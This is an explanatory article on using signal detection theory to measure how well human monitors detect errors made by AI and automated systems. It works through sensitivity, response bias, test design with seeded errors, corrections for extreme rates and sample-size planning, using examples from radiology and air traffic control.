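# Signal detection theory and the human monitoring of automated systems: measuring sensitivity and response bias

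## What signal detection theory separates in a monitor's work

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Psychologists and engineers developed it in the 1950s to study how people detect faint lights and sounds. Researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, industrial inspection, baggage screening, lie detection and jury verdicts. The theory divides a person's performance into sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell one kind of case from another, and response bias, which is how readily the person answers "yes" regardless of the case.

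Sensitivity and response bias both matter to anyone who has to watch an automated system and report its errors. Such human oversight is a common safeguard for AI in high-risk settings, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list error detection as one way oversight can reduce harm, in which a person identifies inadequate behavior by the system and decides whether to override it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. An overseer who misses errors may be unable to see them, or may see something suspicious but not report it. These failures need different remedies, and a count of missed errors isn't enough to distinguish them.

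### One monitor and four outcomes

Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that reads head CT scans for bleeding. Each of the tool's readings is either correct or wrong. If a senior radiologist checks them, she either passes or flags each one, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Radiologist flags the reading | Radiologist passes the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is wrong | Hit | Miss |
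| The reading is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The "signal" here is the tool's error, not the bleeding. The radiologist scores a hit if she flags a reading in which the tool overlooked a bleed or reported one in a healthy brain.

Suppose she checks 100 wrong readings and 100 correct ones, and flags 80 of the wrong readings and 20 of the correct ones. Her hit rate H, the share of wrong readings that she flags, is .80. Her false-alarm rate F, the share of correct readings that she flags, is .20. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so these add no further information.

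Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other. A monitor who flags every reading has a hit rate of 1.00 but may be unable to tell signal from noise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test that shows only faces the participant has already studied. A perfect score could come from someone with an excellent memory or from an amnesic who says "yes" to every face. According to the encyclopedia, researchers still make the mistake of testing only one kind of case surprisingly often.

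### From evidence to report

In signal detection theory, the monitor combines the evidence in each case into a single impression of how strongly it points to an error. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a walker on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps, sees a vague outline and has to decide whether anyone is there. For the radiologist, the evidence might include the shape of a shadow, its position and the mismatch between the scan and the tool's output.

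This impression varies even among cases of the same kind. The variation is partly external, because scans differ in quality and bleeds differ in size, and partly internal, because attention fluctuates and the nervous system is noisy. Wrong readings look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but a few sound readings look very suspicious and a few wrong ones look fine. The two kinds of case therefore form overlapping distributions when plotted by strength of evidence. In the standard version of the model, both are normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation.

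Where the curves overlap, no rule can sort the cases perfectly, so the monitor must choose a criterion and report an error whenever the evidence exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the error distribution above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound distribution above it. On this account, a false alarm is a response to misleading evidence that was strong enough to exceed the criterion, rather than a random guess.

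Occasionally an investigator can observe both the evidence and the criterion directly. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. A monitor's evidence, however, is usually private, so an investigator sees only the reports and has to infer the distance between the curves and the position of the criterion from H and F.

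### Sensitivity, criterion and likelihood ratio

Working backwards requires a function, z, that turns a proportion into a distance. On a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84, z(.20) is −0.84 and z(.95) is 1.64.

Now put the zero of the evidence scale at the mean of the sound cases, and measure everything in standard deviations. The errors have their mean some distance to the right. That distance is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Call the position of the criterion k. A proportion F of the sound cases lies above it, which means that k = −z(F). A proportion H of the errors lies above it too, which puts the criterion z(H) below the errors' mean, so that k = d′ − z(H). Since these are the same point,

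d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A d′ of 0 means the monitor cannot tell errors from sound cases, and larger values mean the monitor can better tell them apart. For the radiologist, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68.

The criterion measure, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the place where the monitor starts to report. The midpoint lies at d′/2, so c is k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

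A monitor with a positive c is conservative, or reluctant to report, and one with a negative c is liberal, or quick to report. The radiologist's c is 0. Published values can be compared directly only if they follow the same convention. Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the noise distribution rather than the midpoint, and the formula and tables in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

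An older measure of bias, β, describes the same criterion as a likelihood ratio. It is the height of the error curve at the criterion, which shows how likely that evidence is if the case is an error, divided by the height of the sound curve, which shows how likely it is if the case is sound. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, the means are 2 standard deviations apart and the criterion lies 0.5 above the lower mean, so H = .9332, F = .3085, d′ = 2 and c = −0.5. At the criterion, the signal curve's height is .1295 and the noise curve's is .3521, so β is .37. This observer will say "yes" to some evidence that is more than twice as likely to come from noise as from a signal.

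With equal variances the two bias measures have a simple relation:

ln β = ½[z(F)² − z(H)²] = c × d′.

In the example, −0.5 × 2 gives −1, which is the natural logarithm of .37. β also changes with sensitivity, even if the monitor's criterion stays the same distance from the midpoint. With c at −0.5, β is .61 when d′ is 1 and .22 when d′ is 3. Many authors now prefer c partly because it does not depend on d′.

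β is easy to confuse with the number of hits per false alarm. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research on long watches, describe it as "the ratio of hits to false alarms", which is wrong. The radiologist's hit rate is four times her false-alarm rate, yet her β is exactly 1, because her criterion lies where the two curves cross.

### Three monitors with the same eye

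Now let two colleagues check the same 200 readings. One is quick to flag and the other is reluctant.

| Monitor | H | F | d′ | c | β | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Quick | .95 | .48 | 1.70 | −0.80 | 0.26 | 73.5% |
| Reluctant | .50 | .05 | 1.64 | +0.82 | 3.9 | 72.5% |

The monitors are about equally able to recognize a wrong reading. Their d′ values run from 1.64 to 1.70, a gap too small to matter in practice. They differ in how much evidence they need before flagging a reading. The quick monitor flags one when the evidence is about a quarter as likely under an error as under sound behavior, while the reluctant monitor waits until it is about four times as likely. Because of this difference, their ranking depends on the measure used. The quick monitor does far better on misses than the reluctant one, who lets half of the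 errors through. The reluctant monitor does best on false alarms, and the balanced monitor has the highest share of correct decisions by a clear margin.

In 1949, before radiology had signal detection theory, L. H. Garland, then president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that the profession found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers traced part of the disagreement to differences in response bias. Radiologists were then told to read all the images with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative criterion. Research on juries shows that instructions can also change bias without changing sensitivity, since the definition of reasonable doubt that jurors hear affects their willingness to convict but not their ability to distinguish guilty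 defendants from innocent ones.

As long as d′ stays the same, a monitor who changes her criterion to reduce misses will raise more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital tells the balanced monitor to miss fewer errors, and she responds by flagging more freely. To bring her misses down from 20 in 100 to 5, she has to let her false alarms rise from 20 in 100 to about 48, which gives her the same rates as the quick monitor. If the hospital complains about false alarms instead, and she cuts them to 5 in 100, she will miss about half of the errors.

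The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, shows all of these options at once. It plots H against F for every criterion that a monitor of fixed sensitivity could adopt. A very strict criterion puts the monitor near the bottom left corner, with few hits and few false alarms, and a very lax one near the top right, with many of both. In between, the curve bows toward the top left corner, which stands for perfect performance, and a higher d′ gives a deeper bow. A rearrangement of the formula for d′ gives the equation of the curve:

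z(H) = d′ + z(F).

According to Landy, sensitivity determines which ROC curve a monitor is on, and bias determines the monitor's position along it. The three monitors in the table are at different places on nearly the same curve. The area under the curve also measures sensitivity. It equals the proportion of times the monitor would pick out the error when shown an error and a sound case side by side. For a d′ of 1.68, the area is about .88.

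To reduce misses and false alarms together, the hospital would have to move its monitors to a higher curve by reducing the overlap between the distributions. The overlap shrinks if errors look more different from sound cases on average or if the evidence varies less. Sharper images or better training might achieve this, but telling monitors to flag more or fewer cases will not. The size of the improvement can be calculated before anyone promises it. With a d′ of 2.5, a monitor who raised 5 false alarms per 100 sound cases would catch about 80 errors in 100, where the reluctant monitor catches 50. A manager who wants the quick monitor's hit rate of .95 together with the reluctant monitor's false-alarm rate of .05 needs a monitor with a d′ of 3.29, roughly double that of any of the three.

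These calculations rely on the two distributions being normal with equal standard deviations. If the real distributions differ from that, d′ will shift somewhat when the criterion does, and it will separate sensitivity from bias less cleanly.

### Origins of the theory

The idea of noisy evidence is much older than the theory. In 1860 the German psychophysicist Gustav Fechner proposed that the sensation from a given weight varies randomly from one lift to the next, so that a lighter weight sometimes feels heavier than a heavy one. But until the 1950s most researchers thought of detection in terms of a threshold. A stimulus below it had no effect on the observer, and a stimulus above it was simply perceived. An observer who had perceived nothing might still say "yes" as a guess, and the false-alarm rate showed how often. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* describes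 the standard repair, a "correction for guessing" that estimates the true rate of detection as

p = (H − F) / (1 − F).

This formula gives .75 for the balanced monitor, .90 for the quick one and .47 for the reluctant one. It is meant to remove the effect of bias, but it gives the highest score to the monitor who flags most freely.

The threshold model also predicts that, if p is fixed, hit rates and false-alarm rates will lie on a straight line as the observer becomes more or less willing to say "yes". The balanced monitor could then cut her false alarms to 5 in 100 and still catch 76 errors, because she would lose only lucky guesses. Under signal detection theory she would catch about 51. Experiments in which observers adopted different degrees of bias produced bowed curves, so researchers rejected this version of the threshold model. Other versions survive, including one Landy describes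 in which observers sometimes distrust their impression of having detected something or nothing. Its ROC consists of two straight segments. Researchers still debate the exact shape of ROC curves, especially in the study of memory.

The alternative came from the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there about ideal signal detectors, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. Tanner and his colleague John Swets published two papers on the subject in 1954. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* dealt with people trying to detect a light against a uniformly lit background. The companion paper, *The human use of information*, reported two experiments in which observers tended to behave in ways that would maximize their expected gain. In 1966 David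 Green and Swets set out the full theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which became the standard reference.

By then, researchers had begun applying the theory to watchkeeping. Norman Mackworth had shown in 1948 that people detect fewer targets as a long watch goes on, and for years afterwards researchers mostly counted detections. At a symposium on vigilance in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent said he had paid little attention to false detections because he had implicitly believed in the guessing correction. Klein and Feltmate recount that he now had reason to doubt it. Other researchers had seen false detections rise and fall with correct ones, and the results of an experiment he had run with Margaret Gregory, using confidence ratings, did not fit the guessing model.

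In the discussion afterwards, another participant reported that practice had increased hits and reduced false alarms, and supposed that Broadbent would call this a stricter criterion. Broadbent disagreed and drew the two distributions on the blackboard. A stricter criterion would have reduced both hits and false alarms, so more hits with fewer false alarms meant that the distributions had moved apart. He suspected that the decline in detections during a watch came instead from a change in the observer's criterion, with d′ unchanged. He and Gregory published their case for this in "Vigilance considered as a statistical decision" in 1963.

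## Defining the errors and building a test

To score hits and false alarms, researchers must first decide which cases called for a "yes". For the radiologist, the signal was a mistake by the AI tool. Researchers often choose a different signal, and that choice can reverse the sign of c.

### Choosing the signal

The signal can be an event in the world, such as bleeding on a scan or two aircraft on course to pass too close. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), the signal was the presence of a given theme in a set of 16 words. Participants, most of whom had help from an AI, scored a hit by recognizing a theme that was there. Langer and colleagues instead treat an inaccurate or unfair output by the AI as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counted a hit when someone followed correct AI advice and a false alarm when someone followed wrong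 advice. So a negative c can mean that a person is inclined to see a theme, report an error or accept advice.

Suppose a tool reads 200 head scans, half of them with bleeding, and tends to report bleeding in healthy brains. A radiologist checks every reading and reverses the ones she thinks are wrong.

| Scan | Tool's reading | Cases | Readings she reverses | Her final reports of bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
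| Bleeding | Bleeding (correct) | 90 | 3 | 87 |
| Bleeding | Clear (wrong) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Healthy | Bleeding (wrong) | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Healthy | Clear (correct) | 60 | 12 | 12 |

If the signal is an error by the tool, she catches 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly reverses 15 of the 150 correct readings. H is .40 and F is .10, which gives a d′ of 1.03 and a c of +0.77, so she is conservative. If the signal is bleeding, she reports it in 95 of the 100 scans that show it and 40 of the 100 that do not. H is .95 and F is .40, which gives a d′ of 1.90 and a c of −0.70, so she is liberal. Her decisions are the same in both calculations. The bias changes direction because she is reluctant to overrule a tool that reports too much bleeding, so she repeats most of its excess reports.

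The two values of d′ also measure different abilities. The lower one measures how well she spots the tool's mistakes, while the higher one, 1.90, measures how well she and the tool together detect bleeding. The tool alone would score 1.53, so a hospital that quoted 1.90 as evidence of good oversight would be crediting her with much of the tool's performance.

If the signal is correct advice instead of the AI's errors, d′ stays the same and c changes sign, because every report of an error becomes a rejection of advice. Berger and colleagues describe the people in their datasets as conservative advice-takers. When these people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a c of about +0.63. If the AI's errors were the signal, c would be about −0.63 and the same people would be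 classed as liberal.

When a person's job is to catch the automation's errors, the natural signal is an error. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took this approach in a late-1980s study of simulated air traffic control. A computer aid pointed out possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally missed one, and the researchers measured how well people detected these failures.

### When "true" and "false" are hard to define

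Real air traffic alerts are harder to classify because controllers intervene. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon lose separation, or come closer together than the rules allow. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, defined a true alert as one where the aircraft would lose separation if nobody acted. They matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said, and none of the alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a failure to keep aircraft properly separated. When controllers responded, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. Such an alert may have been unnecessary from the start, or the danger may have been real until the controller removed it. Determining which was true would have required an extensive review of flight paths and flight plans.

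An alert can also be correct but come too late to prevent the loss of separation, which Allendoerfer and colleagues call "Hit But Late". They call the opposite case "False Alert But Early". For example, two aircraft may be heading for the same point, but one is due to turn in 12 seconds and the alerting system has no data about the turn. Making the system look further ahead reduces late hits but increases early false alerts. A hit can still be a nuisance if the controller is already dealing with the problem or somebody else is responsible for it.

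The same researchers gave different figures for how many alerts were unnecessary. In 2007 they reported that 62% of conflict alerts on the cruising part of flights, and 44% of those nearer airports, received no response. After also considering how long alerts lasted and when controllers acted, they estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisances or unnecessary. A year later, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, gave 62% and 44% as the unnecessary shares. A false-alarm rate calculated from these alerts would therefore depend on which estimate was used.

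Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, proposed a way to score cases that are neither clearly signal nor clearly noise. In their example, the legal minimum separation between aircraft is 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller with many climbing and descending aircraft may treat a gap of 8 miles as urgent, but may not worry about a gap of 6 miles in level flight. They therefore give each case a value between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it is a signal. If a controller acts on a case with a value of .7, it counts as .7 of a hit and .3 of a false alarm. If she lets it pass, it counts as .7 of a miss and .3 of a correct rejection. The scores depend on how the tester assigns the values, so the tester should fix the rule for assigning them before seeing any responses.

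A simulator offers a more direct solution, because the tester can run each scenario with nobody intervening and see whether the aircraft lose separation.

### Establishing the truth

A test must establish the truth about each case independently of the monitor. If an organization counts only the errors that its monitors reported, every monitor will have a perfect hit rate. One alternative is expert review. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a review of 315 conflict alerts produced over 11 months by a West African system, in which experts classified 313 as false. Reviewers should not know what the monitor decided, because that could influence their judgment.

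A benchmark's official answers need checking too. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied an automated system that decides whether to show or withhold an AI's answers to questions about a database. One benchmark's official scoring rule marked only 54.2% of the AI's answers as correct. The rule rejected some right answers because of their form, such as 0.83 instead of 83%, and some of the benchmark's reference answers were wrong. A tester who relied on that rule would record a miss when a human monitor passed a correct answer that the rule had rejected.

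Some errors have no agreed definition. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all be satisfied at once. A tester can still choose one definition and score monitors against it, but d′ will then measure only their ability to detect unfairness under that definition.

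### Seeding errors

Natural errors are often rare, and nobody knows where all of them are, so testers usually plant some. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design for testing AI systems that review scientific papers. Each paper has one clean copy and three copies with about four errors each. The errors cover mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues, and each type appears once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. The clean copies show how often a reviewer raises false alarms. Spreading the errors over three copies keeps the number in each copy realistic. The design would also work for human reviewers, as long as nobody saw two copies of the same paper.

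The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven that they missed were cases where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. People may not share this weakness, but a test without omissions would not show whether they do.

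If the monitor's job is to check text from a live AI, a program can insert errors after the AI has replied. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for a work-sample test, in which job candidates do realistic tasks with an AI assistant. The designers first told the AI to make the mistakes itself, but it refused to state falsehoods about the candidate's materials and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away. They now have the program insert types of error that published studies have found to be common in AI-written summaries, such as claims that the source does not support.

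Planted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that an AI had written into papers and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. A monitor might notice the awkward passage without understanding what was wrong with the claim. If a radiologist catches 80% of planted errors but would catch only 60% of natural ones, and her false-alarm rate is .20 for both, the test will give her a d′ of 1.68, although her d′ for natural errors is 1.09.

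Reusing the system's own past errors avoids some of this, but only includes errors that somebody noticed. A tester can also ask people who will not take the test to guess which cases are planted, then rewrite the ones they identify.

### Sound cases and false alarms

Peh and colleagues argue that a test that scores only hits favors suspicious candidates. Suppose two candidates check an AI's draft that contains ten false statements and ten true ones. The first corrects nine of the false statements but also changes seven of the true ones. The second corrects seven false statements and changes one true one. The first candidate scores higher on hits but has a d′ of only 0.76, compared with 1.81 for the second, because d′ also accounts for false alarms. An employer who hired on hits alone would choose the first candidate, who is worse at telling true statements from false ones and would damage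 most of the sound work.

Test designers also have to choose the true statements carefully. If they are all bland, a candidate can do well by changing whatever looks odd, without checking anything against the source. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend placing surprising but true statements beside the errors. In their scheme, a candidate passes only by catching the errors and leaving the correct content alone. They have tried their grading rules only on simulated candidates, so they have not yet shown that surprising statements separate careful people from suspicious ones. The argument about scoring only hits doesn't depend on that, since it follows from the arithmetic.

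Cases assumed to be sound may contain errors that the tester doesn't know about. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and that human researchers confirmed 263 of them, an average of more than four per paper. The papers probably contained more, because the checker found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in a separate test. A tester who used such papers as clean copies would score a reader's correct detections as false alarms.

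Mislabeled cases can substantially change the results. Suppose that 10 of the 100 "correct" readings in the balanced radiologist's test are actually wrong. She flags 80% of wrong readings and 20% of correct ones, so she will flag about 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. Her apparent false-alarm rate will be .26, and her d′ will fall from 1.68 to 1.48. A better monitor would find more of the hidden errors, and her measured d′ would fall further. To correct for this, independent experts should re-examine every false alarm. They should also re-examine a sample of the cases that the monitor passed, because reviewing false alarms alone can raise a monitor's score but never lower it.

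### Recording responses and reasons

The record needs to cover every case, including those where the monitor did nothing. Silence normally counts as a "no", but Allendoerfer and colleagues list several reasons why a controller might not respond to an alert. The aircraft might be on a training flight with an agreed path, the pilot might have been on another controller's frequency, or the controller might have judged that no action was necessary or not have seen or heard the alert. Only the last is a failure to notice. Asking the monitor for an explicit "pass" on each case removes much of the doubt. Where that would disrupt the job, the tester can at least record what was on the screen and interview the monitor afterwards.

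A test also needs a rule for when a late response counts as a miss. Among controllers whose first response to a conflict alert was an instruction to change course, the median response time was about 88 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues think the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. A 30-second limit would have counted many of these decisions as misses. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) conclude in *The Complexity of Signal Detection* that standard signal detection theory gives an incomplete account of such work, because controllers often act without an alert or wait until they know more.

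A report can also be correct for the wrong reason. If the tool has missed a bleed and the radiologist flags the reading because of a harmless shadow elsewhere, she scores a hit without seeing the bleed. The simplest check is to ask what is wrong and where. Benk and Miller asked participants who saw a theme to name the words that supported it. Peh and colleagues go further with a test in which candidates submit their work, lose access to the AI, and then answer questions about what they submitted. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

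Hits made for the right reason are best reported next to d′ rather than used in place of all hits when calculating it. A monitor who flags harmless shadows will also flag them in sound cases, so her false-alarm rate already lowers d′ to account for some of the hits she made for the wrong reason. Removing those hits from the hit rate too would penalize her twice.

### Matching the test to the job

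If half the cases in a test contain errors, a monitor will probably come to expect them and may report them more readily than at work, where one case in a hundred might be wrong. The test should therefore match the job's error rate, pace, shift length and competing duties as far as possible. At a realistic error rate, few cases contain errors, so the test must be long to estimate H precisely. If that is impractical and the tester uses a higher error rate, the tester should report both rates and not assume that c will be the same on the job. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that findings about oversight may not transfer between settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test after the AI system or the staff change.

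Monitors may also change their behavior because they know about the test. Airports insert false threats among real bags partly to keep screeners alert, but a test of everyday performance loses its value if the planted errors make monitors more alert than usual. An employer can tell staff that tests take place without saying when, and can mix planted errors into ordinary work, as long as someone removes each one before anyone acts on it. The planted errors also need replacing, because once monitors have discussed a case, a correct report may show only that they remember it.

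## Calculating sensitivity and bias from the results

Suppose a hospital hides 20 wrong readings among 200 sound ones and asks a radiologist to check all 220. She flags 16 of the wrong readings and 20 of the sound ones. Her hit rate H is 16/20, or .80, and her false-alarm rate F is 20/200, or .10. The z function turns these rates into 0.84 and −1.28, so

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −½[0.84 + (−1.28)] = 0.22.

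A spreadsheet can do this in one step. Stanislaw and Todorov list the commands for several packages. In Excel, =NORMSINV(0.8)-NORMSINV(0.1) returns the d′ of 2.12. The easiest mistake is to divide by the wrong total when calculating F, the share of the 200 sound readings that she flagged. If the hospital divided her 20 false alarms by her 36 flags, it would get .56, the share of her flags that were wrong.

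With a d′ of 2.12, she would pick out the wrong reading about 93% of the time if she saw it beside a sound one. Her c is slightly positive, and the matching β is 1.6, so she appears to be a capable monitor who is a little reluctant to report. But the hit rate used to calculate both sensitivity and bias comes from only 20 cases.

### When a rate is 0 or 1

If she had caught all 20 errors, H would have been 1 and the formula would have failed. No point on a normal curve has all of the area under the curve to its left, so z(1) is infinite and so is d′. A monitor with no false alarms causes the same problem, because z(0) is minus infinity. Peh and colleagues expect this to be common in tests of people who check AI output, because each test contains few errors. A monitor who catches 90% of errors in the long run has a 59% chance of catching all of them in a test with 5 errors, and a 12% chance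 in a test with 20.

A perfect score on a short test rarely means perfect discrimination. With more cases the monitor would probably have missed one. The log-linear correction allows for this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of errors and sound cases:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (errors + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound cases + 1).

The radiologist's corrected rates are 16.5/21, or .786, and 20.5/201, or .102. These give a d′ of 2.06 and a c of 0.24. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every monitor, including those whose rates are not extreme. The main alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 0.5/N and 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of cases behind the rate. If she had caught all 20 errors, her d′ would have been 3.25 under the log-linear correction and 3.24 under the 1/(2N) rule.

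*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) corrections by simulating 10,000 tests for each combination of sensitivity, criterion and test length. The log-linear estimates of d′ were too low on average, but usually closer to the true value. The 1/(2N) estimates could be too high or too low. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of .05 and 100 trials, the log-linear estimates averaged 2.98 and the 1/(2N) estimates averaged 3.12. The errors grew as the criterion moved away from neutral. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 who said "yes" to 95% of the noise trials, the 1/(2N) estimates averaged 0.56.

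Few monitors are that liberal, and the psychologist Helena Kadlec objected that Hautus's conditions were unrealistic. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, agreed with her and used the 1/(2N) rule. In the more ordinary case of the hospital's test, a monitor with a true hit rate of .80 and a true false-alarm rate of .10 has a true d′ of 2.12. Tests of this size would give an average estimate of 2.11 with the log-linear correction and 2.18 with the 1/(2N) rule. The log-linear correction does better here, although both errors are small compared with the variation from one test to the next.

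Neither correction can recover the true hit rate of a monitor with a perfect score. If she catches every error, her corrected hit rate depends only on how many errors there were. With a corrected false-alarm rate of .102, she would get a d′ of 2.65 on a test with 5 errors, 3.25 with 20 and 3.85 with 100. Her c would fall from −0.06 to −0.65 over the same range, so she would also look more liberal on the test with more errors.

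Monitors therefore need tests of the same size if the hospital is to compare them. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, simulated 5,000 experiments in which every person had a d′ of 2.56. Half the people in each experiment had 20 signal and 20 noise trials, and the other half had 80 of each. With the 1/(2N) rule, the group with the short test scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Dropping people with extreme scores, or retesting them until they make a mistake, also biases the average. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found that sample size, differences among the people tested and task difficulty can also distort d′.

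For most monitoring tests, researchers should choose the log-linear correction before seeing the results, apply it to every monitor and publish the raw counts beside the sensitivity and bias measures. If many monitors have perfect scores, the test needs more errors or ones that are harder to detect.

### The margin of error

Another set of 20 errors would probably have given the radiologist a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of this variation is an approximation that Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967:

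variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [nₛφ(z_H)²] + F(1 − F) / [nₙφ(z_F)²].

Here nₛ is the number of errors, nₙ is the number of sound cases, z_H and z_F are short for z(H) and z(F), and φ is the height of the normal curve at those points. The term H(1 − H)/nₛ is the sampling variance of H, and dividing it by φ² converts it to the z scale. When a rate is close to 0 or 1, the curve is low and a small change in the rate changes z a lot, so extreme rates give less certain estimates.

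For the radiologist, φ is .280 at 0.84 and .175 at −1.28. The errors contribute .16/(20 × .280²), or .102, to the variance, and the sound cases contribute .09/(200 × .175²), or .015. The sum is .117, and the standard error is its square root, 0.34. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 2.12, from roughly 1.5 to 2.8. In the side-by-side comparison, these limits correspond to correctly identifying the erroneous reading 85% and 98% of the time.

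The standard error of c is half that of d′, because c is minus half the sum of the same two z values. Here it is 0.17, and the interval for c runs from about −0.1 to 0.55. A neutral or slightly liberal monitor could easily have produced these results, so the hospital can't yet conclude that she is reluctant to report.

With so few errors, a single response can noticeably change d′. One more hit would have raised hers to 2.32, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1.96.

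The formula is less reliable in small tests. Miller instead lists every possible number of hits and false alarms, works out the probability of each, and calculates the variance of d′ directly. He compared the two methods and found the usual interval quite accurate for d′ up to 2.5 if there are more than 50 to 100 trials of each kind. The hospital's test has only 20 errors. Miller's method, with the 1/(2N) rule for extreme rates, gives a standard error of 0.37 instead of 0.34, which widens the interval to about 1.4 to 2.9.

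The formula can also greatly overstate the uncertainty. Suero and colleagues simulated 72 combinations of sensitivity, criterion and test length, and estimated the variance from the observed rates, as a tester would have to. With a d′ of 3, a criterion half a standard deviation from neutral and 30 trials of each kind, the formula's estimates were 140% too high on average. Miller's method was never off by more than 18% on average. Suero and colleagues recommend Miller's method for general use and supply R code for it. The short formula is good enough for planning a test, and it shows where the uncertainty comes from.

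### How many errors to seed

Almost nine-tenths of the variance in the radiologist's d′ comes from the 20 seeded errors. Adding one more seeded error would reduce the variance nearly 70 times as much as adding one more sound case. The table shows how the margin of error changes if her hit rate stays at .80 and her false-alarm rate at .10.

| Seeded errors | Sound cases | Standard error of d′ | 95% interval |
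|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.34 | 1.45 to 2.79 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.33 | 1.47 to 2.77 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.32 | 1.49 to 2.75 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.26 | 1.62 to 2.63 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.19 | 1.76 to 2.49 |
| 110 | 110 | 0.21 | 1.71 to 2.54 |

Adding 1,800 sound cases reduces the standard error less than adding 20 errors does. Even an unlimited supply of sound cases would leave it at 0.32. The last row has 220 cases, like the first, but divides them evenly between errors and sound cases, which reduces the standard error by more than a third.

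Telling two monitors apart takes more data than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. For two monitors with results like the radiologist's, the standard error of the difference is 0.48, so their scores would have to differ by about 0.95 before the 95% interval excluded zero. Rankings are even less reliable, because if ten equally able monitors took this test, the best and worst scores would differ by about 1 on average through chance alone.

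Researchers often plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. This requires a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8. In the table below, the first monitor has the radiologist's rates and the second has the same false-alarm rate but a lower hit rate.

| Second monitor's hit rate | Difference in d′ | Errors per monitor, with ten sound cases for each error | Errors per monitor, with equal numbers of errors and sound cases |
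|---|---|---|---|
| .44 | 1.0 | 34 | 75 |
| .63 | 0.5 | 134 | 300 |
| .72 | 0.25 | 554 | 1,215 |

The original test, with its 20 errors, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ only if the difference is about 1.3 or more. That is the difference between a monitor who catches 80% of the errors and one who catches about a third. A hospital that wants to know whether one radiologist is slightly better than another would need a much longer test.

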